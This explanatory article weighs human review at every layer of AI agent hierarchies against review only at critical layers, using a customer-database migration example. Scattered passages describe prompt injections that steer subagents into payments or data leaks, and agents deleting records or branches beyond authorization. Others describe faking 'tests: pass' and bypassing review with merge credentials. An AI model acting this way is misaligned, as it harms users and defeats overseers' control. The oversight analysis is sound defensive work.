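# Human supervision of agent hierarchies: review at every layer or only at critical layers

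## Agent hierarchies and two ways for people to supervise them

An agent hierarchy is a set of AI agents in which higher agents assign tasks to lower ones and receive their results. Companies use them for jobs too large for one agent, such as rewriting a big program or researching a broad question. The lowest agents often produce work faster than a person can read it. Builders and researchers disagree about where human review belongs. Some want a check at every level. Others want people to review only the few decisions that determine most of the others. A third group would have software do the routine checking and people supervise the software. A fourth would slow or redesign the agents until a person can follow them.

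### From a goal to a plan, briefs and actions

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model calls a tool, such as a web search or a command on a computer, reads the result and chooses its next step, repeating this until it finishes the job or reaches a limit. According to The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1*, an agent differs from ordinary automation because it makes its own plan instead of only executing one that somebody wrote in advance.

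The agent at the top of a hierarchy is the orchestrator. It turns a person's goal into a plan and assigns the parts to other agents. A subagent is an agent that works on a task assigned by another agent, and it may have subagents of its own.

Anthropic's research feature follows this sequence. When a user asks a question, the lead agent plans an approach and saves the plan, because in a very long run the earliest text drops out of the model's working memory. It then starts several subagents at once and gives each a brief with an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of the task. Each subagent searches, judges the results, searches again and returns its findings. The lead agent combines the findings and either answers or starts more subagents. In the 2025 version, it waited for each batch to finish and could not steer subagents mid-task, so even the lead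 agent could not correct a bad brief until the batch was done.

At first, the lead agent often gave its subagents bad briefs. When it wrote only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. The lead agent had divided the work badly, though each search was sound on its own.

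Many systems write out a plan before acting on it. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a central planner breaks the user's goal into subtasks and arranges them in a directed acyclic graph. This is a diagram whose arrows show which subtasks must come first or supply data to others, and the arrows never form a loop. The other agents stay idle until the planner assigns them a subtask. This design appeals to supervisors because they can read the plan before the first action.

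A hierarchy of this kind has three layers: the plan, the task briefs and the actions. In *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, Moore (2025) writes that higher agents usually plan further ahead and in more abstract terms, while lower ones handle detail. Higher agents pass goals down, and lower agents report back. Moore notes a trade-off in the number of reports. With too few, the agents at the top lose track of what is happening below, and with too many they cannot keep up. Summaries reduce the load, but Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that critical details often disappear after several handoffs through an orchestrator. A person who reads only the reports that reach the top may therefore miss those details.

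Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, adopted a hierarchy of agents after first giving them all equal rank and letting them claim tasks from a shared file. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for one another to release locks on the file. Removing the locks helped, but the agents still avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor then separated the roles. Planners create tasks and can start sub-planners for specific areas, workers carry out the tasks, and a judge agent decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of agents organized this way spent close to a week writing a web browser of more than a million lines of code, an experiment that Fortune (2026) reported in January.

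The layers are not always this clearly defined. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematics problem. The newest agents create their own structures to suit the task, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. A supervisor of such a system may first have to find out which agent is directing which.

### A worked example: moving a customer database

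Suppose a company uses a hierarchy of 45 agents to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. One orchestrator writes the plan, four lead agents turn it into task briefs, and 40 workers carry out the briefs. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Layer | Written or taken by | Per hour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 1 orchestrator | 1 | Move billing records before support records, and keep the old database running until the totals match |
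| Task briefs | 4 lead agents | 24 | Copy the addresses of French customers, convert the country names to codes, leave payment details alone, list the rows that fail |
| Actions | 40 workers | 1,200 | Run one copy command on 500 rows |

Each lead agent writes six briefs an hour and each worker takes an action every two minutes, a moderate pace for software. But one plan leads to 24 briefs, and each brief leads to 50 actions on average. Together, the workers at the bottom layer take an action every three seconds, far too often for one reviewer to read each one carefully.

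A reader also learns different things from each layer. The plan tells a reader that billing records go first, but not that a worker has mangled the accents in French street names. The copy command shows exactly which 500 rows moved, but a reader who sees only that command cannot tell whether they should have moved yet.

### In the loop and on the loop

The two basic ways to supervise the migration differ in what happens when the supervisor says nothing. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before it proceeds. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds by default while a person watches and can step in.

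When a supervisor doesn't respond, the first arrangement delays work, while the second lets mistakes through. Suppose a worker finds two customer records that look like duplicates and proposes to merge them while the supervisor is in a meeting. Under the first arrangement, the records are still separate an hour later, and any task that depends on the merge is late. Under the second, the records have been merged, and if the customers were a father and son with the same name and address, someone now has to separate the records again.

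Both arrangements are older than AI agents. From the 1970s on, the engineer Thomas Sheridan of MIT and others studied supervisory control, in which a person intermittently programs a computer and receives information from it while the computer runs a machine. Often the machine either runs on its own while an operator checks and adjusts it from time to time, or carries out an instruction, reports back and waits for the next. These two forms are close to the modern arrangements, although in the second the machine waits between jobs instead of before a risky step. A list published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society gives the supervisor's functions as planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience, and does not include approving single steps.

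The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" owe much to the debate about autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, divided robotic weapons into three classes. A human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does so under the supervision of an operator who can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon does so without human input. The US Air Force already used the first two terms, and expected people to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" as machines took over more combat decisions. A follow-up by Human Rights Watch (2013) matched the on-the-loop class to what a 2012 US directive calls a human-supervised autonomous weapon system.

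Real weapons proved hard to classify as having a person in the loop or on the loop. The C-RAM is an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. In a US Army publication that Human Rights Watch cites, a human operator certifies the target, which sounds like a person in the loop. The robotics writer Peter Singer describes the same operator as having only a veto and half a second to use it, which is on the loop at best. Human Rights Watch therefore counts a weapon as fully autonomous, whatever its label, if supervision is so limited that the operator makes no practical difference. American Patriot missile batteries showed the danger in Iraq in 2003, when they threatened friendly forces.

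Writers on AI agents use the terms even more loosely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply "human-in-the-loop" to people who give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. They trace the term to aviation, where the person must prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises the action; and machine learning, where the person's responses help to train the model. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) uses it for a person who can review and steer an agent throughout its work, who could equally be described as on the loop. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) argues that in many systems with this label the person makes the decisions and the AI only advises, so "AI-in-the-loop" would be more accurate. Because usage varies this much, a company buying a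 "human-in-the-loop" product needs to ask what the product does when nobody responds.

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving many requests. It mostly affects the person in the loop, who has to keep clicking for the work to continue. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, affects either kind of supervisor. Singer saw it in the C-RAM's operators, few of whom were willing to challenge a machine they believed had better judgment.

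### Both loops in one system

Most practical designs mix the two. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) presents an interface for supervising several agents, with a trip to San Francisco as the example. The user describes the trip, and the orchestrator proposes goals for the flight, hotel and itinerary. The user can edit the goals and their constraints and must confirm them before the orchestrator assigns any work, so the user is in the loop at this stage. The agents then work without further approval while the user, now on the loop, follows progress on each goal on a screen. If the outbound flight clashes with an evening show, the orchestrator pauses the affected branches and suggests repairs. This brings the user back into the loop for the flight, while other branches, such as the hotel, continue with the user only monitoring them.

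Where the user looks depends on an automated check. For each goal a piece of software called the verifier reports whether the agents have achieved it, along with a score:

score = (hard constraints met ÷ all hard constraints) + λ × (soft constraints met ÷ all soft constraints)

Hard constraints are requirements, soft constraints are preferences, and λ sets how much the preferences count. The separate yes-or-no report matters because the score alone could mislead. With λ at 0.5, a booking that meets every requirement and no preference scores 1.0, and so does one that meets half the requirements and every preference. OrchVis also hides the assignment of tasks to subagents unless the user opens it, so by default nobody reads the middle layer. Zhou left user studies for later work, so the design is evidence that the two loops fit together in one system, but not that people supervise better with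 it.

The software developer Oskar Groth uses a similar mixture in daily work. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (2026), Groth describes one orchestrator per project, which opens a separate thread for each piece of work and does no building itself. The threads run on their own, and Groth can watch them write code but does not have to. When a thread has a pull request (a proposed change to the code) ready, it waits for Groth to decide whether to accept it. For a time, coloured markers in the thread titles showed which threads had a change to approve, needed an answer or were stuck.

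The company with the database could do the same. The orchestrator might need the head of data to approve its plan, while the lead agents and workers proceed as an engineer monitors them with a stop button. Workers could also need approval before deleting anything from the old database.

### Critical layers, gates and escalation

That arrangement puts human approval where a mistake would do the most harm. A critical layer, short for critical inflection layer, is one whose decisions determine much of what follows or cannot be undone. The plan meets the first criterion because 24 briefs and 1,200 actions depend on it. The second criterion is about reversibility, the extent to which someone can undo an action without unreasonable expense or effort. Copying 500 rows to the new database is easy to reverse, but deleting them from the old one may not be, and the deletion is permanent if the backups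 are bad.

The two grounds can point to different places in the hierarchy. Most of the 1,200 actions are harmless copies, and the few irreversible deletions are scattered among them at the bottom, far from the plan. People who reviewed only the top layer would miss the deletions, while reviewing the whole bottom layer would make the deletions hard to spot among so many copies. The term "critical layer" fits the plan better than it fits a single deletion, which is only one action within a layer.

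This may be one reason the phrase is rare. Most of the literature uses terms such as checkpoints, intervention points or approval gates, which are moments in a run and can fall at any level. Anthropic's definition of an agent, as quoted by The Decoder, includes pauses for human feedback at checkpoints or when the agent meets an obstacle. The idea is much the same: people should focus on decisions with large or lasting consequences.

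A gate is a point at which work stops until a reviewer lets it through. The reviewer can be a person or an automated reviewer, which is a model or rule that checks an agent's work in place of a person. In one pattern from Anthropic's guide, one agent produces a draft and a second accepts it or sends it back with comments. Anthropic cautions that the second agent is only as good as its criteria, and that it will approve whatever it gets if it is told only to check whether the work is good. The two agents can also get stuck in a loop when the first can't fix the problems the second finds. Anthropic therefore recommends limiting the number of rounds, after which the system may pass the matter to a person. This is an example of escalation, which means passing a decision up to a higher reviewer, and eventually to a person, when a set condition is met.

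A gate with an automated reviewer pauses the work without involving a human. In the migration, a rule could hold any brief that mentions payment details until a second model has checked it, and send the brief to an engineer only if that model flags a problem. The engineer would never learn of the other briefs. Whether this counts as human supervision of the briefs depends on how well the second model selects which ones to send.

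### Layers of agents and layers of oversight

The word "layer" has a second meaning in writing on oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. Its proposed framework separates a task layer, where the work happens, from an oversight layer, where people watch the work and correct it. All 45 agents in the migration, including the orchestrator, belong to the task layer.

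Gaube and colleagues then divide the oversight layer by the overseers' purpose. Real-time oversight means watching the work as it happens and halting or changing individual outputs before they cause harm, as when a radiologist corrects an error in a patient's AI-written report. Systemic oversight means looking for patterns across many cases and changing the system itself, for instance by retraining a model whose accuracy has drifted. Compliance oversight means enforcing laws and contracts.

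| | Real-time oversight | Systemic oversight | Compliance oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Reject this hour's plan | Rewrite the orchestrator's instructions after a week of poor plans | Check that the plan keeps European records in Europe |
| Task briefs | Correct one brief | Give the lead agents a better template | Check that briefs leave out data the workers have no right to see |
| Actions | Stop one deletion | Take away the workers' permission to delete | Audit the log of who changed which record |

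The rows are layers of agents and the columns are layers of oversight. One person can work in several of the nine cells, because the framework's roles are not individuals. For example, an engineer who stops a deletion at noon may remove the permission that allowed it that evening. Both loop terms belong chiefly to the first column, real-time oversight. Gaube and colleagues suggest that real-time oversight may be infeasible in systems of many interacting agents, so developers might also have to build in limits before the agents start.

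Other frameworks divide the layers differently. In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) use four layers: provenance, application logic, human oversight, and governance and redress. They treat human oversight as a single layer and criticize the literature for calling for it without stating which person reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule the system. A description of the migration can leave out the same details. "An engineer supervises the agents" could describe someone who reads every brief and can cancel it, or someone who gets an hourly summary from the orchestrator and has no access to the old database.

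## The case for a check at every layer

A demand for checks at every layer can mean that a person should review the plan, the briefs and the actions, or only that a person or an automated reviewer should check each of them. The second version takes far fewer resources to carry out and has far more defenders.

### A person at every layer, or something at every layer

It is hard to find anyone who defends the strict human version, in which a person approves each plan, brief and action. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) that approving each action becomes impossible as agents take on longer and more complex chains of action. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to that report, including staff of leading AI developers. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) states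 that a person may be able to supervise one agent in detail, but not hundreds.

A human check at every layer still makes sense on a small scale. If the database migration used one lead agent and two slow workers, an engineer could read all three layers and compare each with what the company wanted. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that reviewers can understand decisions and answer for them as long as the decisions arrive no faster than a person can verify them. Anthropic offers an automated substitute for approvals in its coding tool, but *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that the substitute does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. A person at every layer is therefore a reasonable choice where actions are few and dangerous, but not at 1,200 actions an hour.

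The broader claim comes from computer security, where "complete mediation" means checking every attempt to use a resource at the moment of use. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, apply the principle to agents. They want software outside the model to approve or reject each tool call, because a prompt telling an agent to behave does not stop it from misbehaving. *Bounded Agents* (2026) similarly proposes infrastructure that checks an agent's permissions before every action. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025), a design for healthcare, the reviewers are themselves agents. They criticize the reasoning of agents at their own tier or below and send some cases to clinicians, often including high-stakes cases in which the agents were more than 90% confident.

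People keep a limited role in these designs. Surapani and colleagues would let low-risk reads proceed with narrow permissions and a log, but would ask a person again before payments, deletions or messages to outsiders.

### Decisions that the layer above never saw

An approved plan leaves many choices open. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal AI agents, each subagent interprets its brief and works in a separate context. This separation keeps excess detail out of the orchestrator's context, but it also means the subagent makes choices that no one above it has seen.

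A worker told to copy the addresses of French customers might select every row with the country code "FR". If the old database lists some of these customers under "France", the command will run without an error but miss them. The person who approved the plan could not have caught this mistake, because the worker had not yet written the command. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, make the general point that the arguments of a tool call, which are the values an agent fills in, can be valid and still be wrong. Surapani and colleagues object to approving a broad set of tools in advance for a related reason, which is that nobody knows yet which calls the agent will make.

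A case that came to light in August 2026 involved an Australian user who had an AI assistant book gym classes. According to Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), which cited ABC News, the assistant removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval and could not reverse the removal. The plan to book a class was good, but the harm came from a step that was not part of it.

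Checking only the bottom layer would not solve the problem either. Zhu and Cai note that a series of permitted calls can add up to a forbidden result. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, an agent reads a sensitive file and then sends an email, and a rule that looks at one call at a time would allow both. A useful check therefore needs some memory of earlier steps. Surapani and colleagues say that limiting what agents can piece together from separately permitted calls is among the main unsolved problems in the field.

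### How delegation hides what the user asked for

Suppose the head of data wants duplicates merged and formatting fixed in the old customer records, and asks the orchestrator to tidy them. The orchestrator adds "tidy old records" to its plan, and the head of data approves the plan because it repeats the request. A lead agent decides that inactive customers are clutter and writes a brief to delete every record with no purchase in five years. A worker issues the command. The database confirms that the worker has permission to delete records, then deletes them.

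The mistake lies between the plan and the brief, since the plan matches the request and the command matches the brief. To find it, a reviewer has to compare the brief with the original request. The worker can't easily do that. Anthropic explains that inside a subagent, the orchestrator's instruction replaces the user's message, which makes the task look fully authorized. Claude Code therefore also checks tasks when one agent hands them to another.

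In a very similar case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent deleted branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only those on the local machine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its automated reviewer identified the action as risky but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent to it.

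Surapani and colleagues call this the transitive delegation problem. Each handoff can shorten or distort the context, until the last agent acts with a valid login but does something with no real connection to what the person authorized. An attacker can exploit this loss of context. In their example, a user asks an orchestrator to summarize invoices in an inbox, and one email contains text requesting a payment. The orchestrator passes the payment request to a finance subagent without saying that the user's task was read-only, and the subagent makes the payment.

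*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses an idea from management theory to explain why the agents comply. A subordinate's "zone of indifference" is the range of orders they carry out without thinking about them. In a long chain, each agent may pass on a slightly wrong instruction because the instruction breaks no rule. Tomašev et al. want agents to question ambiguous requests even when the requests look technically safe.

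*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simple model of how the losses accumulate. If each handoff loses the person's intent with probability ε, the chance of losing it somewhere in k handoffs is:

loss = 1 − (1 − ε)^k

With ε at 3%, the loss is 14.1% over five handoffs and 26.3% over ten. In the migration, an instruction goes through three handoffs, from the head of data to the orchestrator, then to a lead agent and then to a worker, so the loss would be 8.7%. The 3% is an assumption, and the model leaves out agents that notice a mistake and correct it.

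The model alone also doesn't show that a check at every layer is better. If a reviewer at each of five handoffs caught half of the losses there, the total would fall to 7.3%. A single reviewer at the end who caught half of all the losses would lower it to 7.1%. The choice depends on whether the reviewer at the end could recognize a loss. Someone who saw only the worker's brief and command would find nothing wrong with the deletion.

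One remedy is to pass down limits along with the task. In *Bounded Agents*, each agent gets only the permissions that the agent above it holds and that its own role requires. The chain also has a budget for irreversible effects, which can shrink on the way down but never grow. If the head of data had let the orchestrator edit records but not delete them, the database would have blocked the deletions in the lead agent's brief. This works less well if another part of the migration legitimately needs deletions, because the software can't infer from "tidy" which ones to allow. The technology for tracing authority is also immature. According to *AI Identity* (2026), common authorization systems handle one handoff well, but none can prove which person authorized a particular action at the third handoff, where the migration's workers are, or at the fourth.

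### Who answers for a step

When the company discovers the deletion a month later, it will want to know who decided on it. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) explains why there may be no clear answer. The orchestrator is nominally in charge but sees little of the subagents' reasoning, while the subagent that controls the action lacks the wider context. Blame may then fall on the person closest to the failure, who in the migration would probably be the engineer with the stop button. The paper calls this position a "moral crumple zone", in which the operator absorbs liability for a failure that he or she could not have prevented.

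Investigators may struggle even to find the fault. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that they may have to reconstruct the chain afterwards, depending on how the developers designed the logs, and that some outcomes have no single point of failure. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which ASD published with its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, lists accountability as one of five kinds of risk. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that the guidance warns that agentic systems can obscure what caused an action.

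Logs alone are not enough supervision. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, most of them research papers, to see which controls they described clearly. Forty clearly described how agents use tools, and 37 clearly described monitoring records. Only six made clear where the system stops for a check, and only four made clear whether the checker is independent of the agent. The sample favored technically detailed documents and could not reveal undisclosed controls, so these counts are weak evidence of how common the controls are. They do suggest that developers describe what agents do more readily than who can stop or judge them.

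A check at every layer could fill part of this gap by recording who or what approved each step, and on what evidence. Tomašev and colleagues go further and propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask a person for fresh authority. Under this rule, the lead agent would have had to ask before ordering the deletion. Accepting liability only means something if a company is bound to pay on the agent's behalf, since software cannot pay damages.

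But adding approvals does not necessarily add responsibility. Romanchuk and Bondar define a "responsibility vacuum" as a decision that goes ahead even though nobody had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it. They argue that when work arrives too fast, reviewers keep approving decisions they no longer understand, and the records look the same as if they had understood them. The argument rests on assumptions about reviewers' limits, and the paper contains no measurements. They propose making someone responsible for a whole batch of decisions, or for the system, instead of for each decision separately.

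### Cost, attention and reliance

Each check adds delay. If work waits ten minutes at each of three gates, the first row moves after half an hour. Zhu and Cai observe that confirming every action can remove the benefit of delegating at all. Automated checks are faster, but Tomašev and colleagues concede that they still add delay and computing costs, which may exceed the value of a small, routine task. They also expect competing agents to skip expensive checks to win on speed or price, unless rules set a minimum.

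More requests also bring approval fatigue, and *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that time pressure makes reviews worse too. Surapani and colleagues describe how tired users grant broad "remember my approval" permissions, after which a system meant to request approval at every step may no longer request it at all.

Reviewers' reliance on one another is a more serious problem because it affects automated checks too. Suppose three reviewers each miss one bad deletion in ten. If they work independently, one in 1,000 gets past all three, but if the second and third only confirm that the first approved, one in ten does, the same as with a single reviewer.

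Romanchuk and Bondar think extra automated checks encourage this habit, because a busy reviewer looks at the passed tests instead of the code. Their example is a program that accepts any output containing "tests: pass", which an agent can write without running a test. A second agent may not help much. Zhu and Cai note that a critic does not provide outside verification if it sees the same misleading context as the agent it is judging. For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent rely on the agent directly below it to inspect the work two levels down, and check that this agent can do so.

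*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that at least one check in the chain should use an independent source. In the migration, a program could count the French customers in both databases without consulting the workers' reports. This count would expose the missing "France" rows even if every agent had approved the copy.

### Cheaper checks

Sampling is one way to cover every layer without reading every action. If 5% of the 1,200 hourly actions share a fault, a random sample of 60 has a better than 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one of the 1,200 is a bad deletion, the sample has just a 5% chance of including it. Sampling therefore works well for catching repeated mistakes and fits the idea of one person answering for a batch, but it is poor protection against a rare, irreversible action.

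Another option is to monitor every layer without pausing the work. In July 2026, ASD advised organizations to consider live monitoring, alerts for unusual behavior, logs and a way to halt agents. This avoids most of the delay, but an alert that arrives after a deletion is too late if the backups are bad. Shi and DiFranzo make the same objection to checkpoints that appear after a payment has been made or a message sent.

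Checks can also be placed only at handoffs, where one agent passes work to another. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes hooks, which let an operator run a check automatically at a chosen event, such as the creation of a subagent. In the migration, this would mean checking 24 briefs an hour and the results that came back, instead of 1,200 actions. A reviewer who had the head of data's original words could catch the order to delete before any worker saw it. But the same reviewer would approve the brief about French addresses, because it was correct, and the worker would still write the command that left some customers behind.

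## The case for human review only at critical layers

The argument for reviewing only critical layers starts from the reviewer's limited time. An engineer's hours don't increase with the number of actions the agents take, so checking a harmless copy operation leaves less time to check the plan. On this view, people should review the decisions that shape the most later work or that nobody can undo, and leave the rest to rules, logs and other software.

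### Attention as a budget

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a fixed number of reviewers can examine each case more closely if they check only some of the cases. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) compares allocating review to dividing limited power among radio channels, where most of the power should go to the channels it improves most. For example, a code reviewer who keeps rechecking a reliable module has less time for a fragile one.

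Asking a reviewer to approve more actions can make a system less safe, according to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026). The paper compares two guards, programs that decide which of a coding agent's actions a person must approve. One sends the reviewer five actions a day and the other sends five hundred. The second appears to provide more oversight, but its routine requests use up the attention the reviewer needs for the one dangerous action. In the paper's demonstration, safety was highest when the guard sent only some actions to the reviewer.

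The evidence that selective review works better in practice is thin. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls the benefit a design claim because it has no measurements of reviewers' time, the depth of their reviews or the defects they missed. Some workflows also have little human review already. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) studied workflows on n8n, a platform for automating tasks, and found a person between the model's output and the resulting action in only 2.78% of them. In another 68.32%, the output led to an action directly or through programmed logic. In such workflows, adopting critical-layer review could mean adding human checks.

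### What a reviewer can see at each point

The plan is the most obvious place for a review. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes Plan Mode, a feature of its coding tool that shows users the whole plan before the tool acts. Users can edit or approve the plan, and can still interrupt the work later. Anthropic introduced the feature because users sometimes tuned out repeated prompts, and says users most want to exercise judgment over the overall strategy. This is evidence of what users prefer, not of whether they catch more mistakes in plans. A reviewer of the plan also doesn't see later commands, such as the one that left out some French customers.

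In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, Luo and Ding (2026) give a mathematical argument for reviewing early. In their model, an agent builds something in stages without fully knowing what the person wants. Each review corrects the work so far and gives the agent more information about the person's wishes. The agent's errors then grow with every stage until the next review. Later reviews take more effort because there is more to read. Under these assumptions, the best schedule for a fixed number of reviews is one where the gaps between them stay the same or get longer. Luo and Ding report that experiments with literature reviews and web pages supported the principle.

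This result supports the critical-layer argument only in part. The gaps between reviews widen because later reviews have a higher cost in the model. If all reviews had the same cost, the best schedule would space them evenly up to the last one. The model doesn't include the assumption that early decisions do more damage than later ones, which is the main reason for treating a plan as critical.

At the handoff to a subagent, a reviewer can catch bad briefs, such as the order to delete inactive customers, and check the subagent's permissions. *Agent-Native Applications* points out that fixed roles cannot settle these permissions in advance, because the agent above may invent the task during the run. A brief to copy addresses should come with permission to read one table and write to another, and a request for more would be a warning sign. The reviewer still cannot see the commands the subagent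 will write.

For an irreversible action, the reviewer sees the exact command and the records it will affect, but may not know why the agent proposed it. The review must also happen before the action. If the agent asks for approval after it has already acted, Zhu and Cai call this notification rather than control.

A trust boundary is a point where data or authority passes between parties that trust each other to different degrees, as when a file leaves the company. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and ask to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the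 request has no reason to refuse.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much context helps reviewers in a study with 80 volunteers, each of whom judged six safe and six unsafe requests. Volunteers who saw a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the exact arguments, the user's original limits and a full log of events approved 32.5%. Another group saw the same facts arranged around the action's combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and approved 24.2%. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance, and each approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whose danger depended on a chain of several steps. Review at a boundary is therefore much weaker if the reviewer sees only the action about to cross it.

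The last candidate is the final merge or release, when a finished change joins the main version of a program or goes into use. The reviewer can then see the whole result. *Guarded Commits* (2026) lists the changed lines, test results, automated code analysis and the project's policies as evidence for the review. It also warns that the agent must not hold credentials that let it merge the change itself, because it could then bypass the review. People can be overconfident even with good evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a specific fault.

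A final review also comes too late to prevent earlier harm. In the migration, it would happen just before staff switched to the new database. If a worker had already deleted the inactive customers from the old one, the totals in the two databases could match and the reviewer might approve the switch. Even fixable mistakes are tedious to find at the end. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and processing invoices. Seven were dissatisfied with checking only at the end, when they had to search the whole history for the first mistake and have the agent redo the work after it.

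### What a minute of review is worth

A company can compare the candidates by estimating how much loss each minute of review prevents:

value per reviewer minute = (chance of error × chance the reviewer catches it × loss avoided) ÷ minutes of review

The table applies this to the migration. All the inputs are invented, and one unit of loss is the harm from one bad ordinary action.

| Item reviewed | Chance of error | Chance of catching it | Loss avoided | Minutes | Value per minute |
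|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 10% | 50% | 100 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Irreversible action | 2% | 40% | 50 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Task brief | 5% | 40% | 10 | 3 | 0.07 |
| Ordinary action | 1% | 14% | 1 | 1/3 | 0.004 |

The plan ranks first for review, but it would rank below the irreversible action if its chance of error were below 4%, if the reviewer caught fewer than one bad plan in five, or if reading it took more than 25 minutes. The irreversible action would also rank first if a mistake caused more than 125 units of loss instead of 50, which is plausible if the lost records are the only copy. A brief would rank equally with the irreversible action if a bad brief caused 30 units of loss, or if the reviewer could check it in one minute.

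Reviewing ordinary actions is worth so little per minute that small changes to the inputs don't affect the ranking. But if an action misclassified as ordinary could cause a loss of 120 units, reviewing it would be worth slightly more per minute than reviewing the plan. The approach therefore depends heavily on whoever decides which actions count as ordinary.

Suppose six of the 1,200 actions in an hour are irreversible. Reviewing everything would take about eight hours. In one hour, an engineer could review the plan, all six irreversible actions and 12 of the 24 briefs, which would prevent an expected loss of 9.8 units. Spending the same hour on ordinary actions would prevent about 0.25 units.

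With no review, the expected loss is about 40 units an hour, and even a well-spent hour of review prevents only a quarter of it. The ordinary actions account for about 12 units, more than the plan's 10. Reviewing them is a poor use of a person's time because the loss is spread over so many actions, but together they still need some protection that takes less of that time, such as sampling or automated checks.

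The formula also needs care when a reviewer can choose how long to spend. A second ten minutes on the plan might only raise the chance of catching an error from 50% to 60%. Those extra minutes would be worth 0.1 each, so the engineer should review the irreversible actions before returning to the plan.

The figures from Hossain and colleagues show the opposite danger, stopping too soon. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with the short description and 33.2 seconds with the arranged facts. If each request carried the risk the table gives for an irreversible action, the quick review would prevent 1.7 units of loss per minute and the slower one 1.4. But the quick review lets through more than twice as many unsafe actions. The extra 17 seconds are worth spending because they prevent 1.1 units of loss per minute, more than the first look at the plan does. However, half the requests in the study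 were unsafe, and reviewers may catch a smaller share when unsafe requests are rare.

An attacker who knew that the company reviewed only plans and deletions could change the inputs to hide an attack among ordinary copies, where the 1% chance of error would no longer apply.

### What official and industry guidance asks

Principle 10 in the 2026 Singapore Consensus companion report on managing the risks of agents calls for human decisions at defined points. How closely people review an action should depend on its risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The principle also allows monitoring, batch review and AI assistance, with approval requirements relaxed as agents prove reliable. Under the same principle, when agents delegate to subagents, whoever runs the orchestration should keep oversight coherent along the whole chain.

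Singapore's government gives more detailed advice in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA is the Infocomm Media Development Authority, and its framework is for organizations that want to use agents. It recommends human approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

- high-stakes actions and decisions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision
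- irreversible actions, such as permanent deletions, payments and messages
- unusual behavior, such as opening a database outside the agent's work
- limits that users set for themselves, such as a maximum purchase price

IMDA also says that someone reviewing a plan may need to edit it, not just accept or reject it, and that the organization could require a written reason when an action is high-risk. To check whether reviews still work, it suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers approve everything or that the agents are good. To tell which, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes giving reviewers test cases with known answers under a normal workload and counting the errors they miss.

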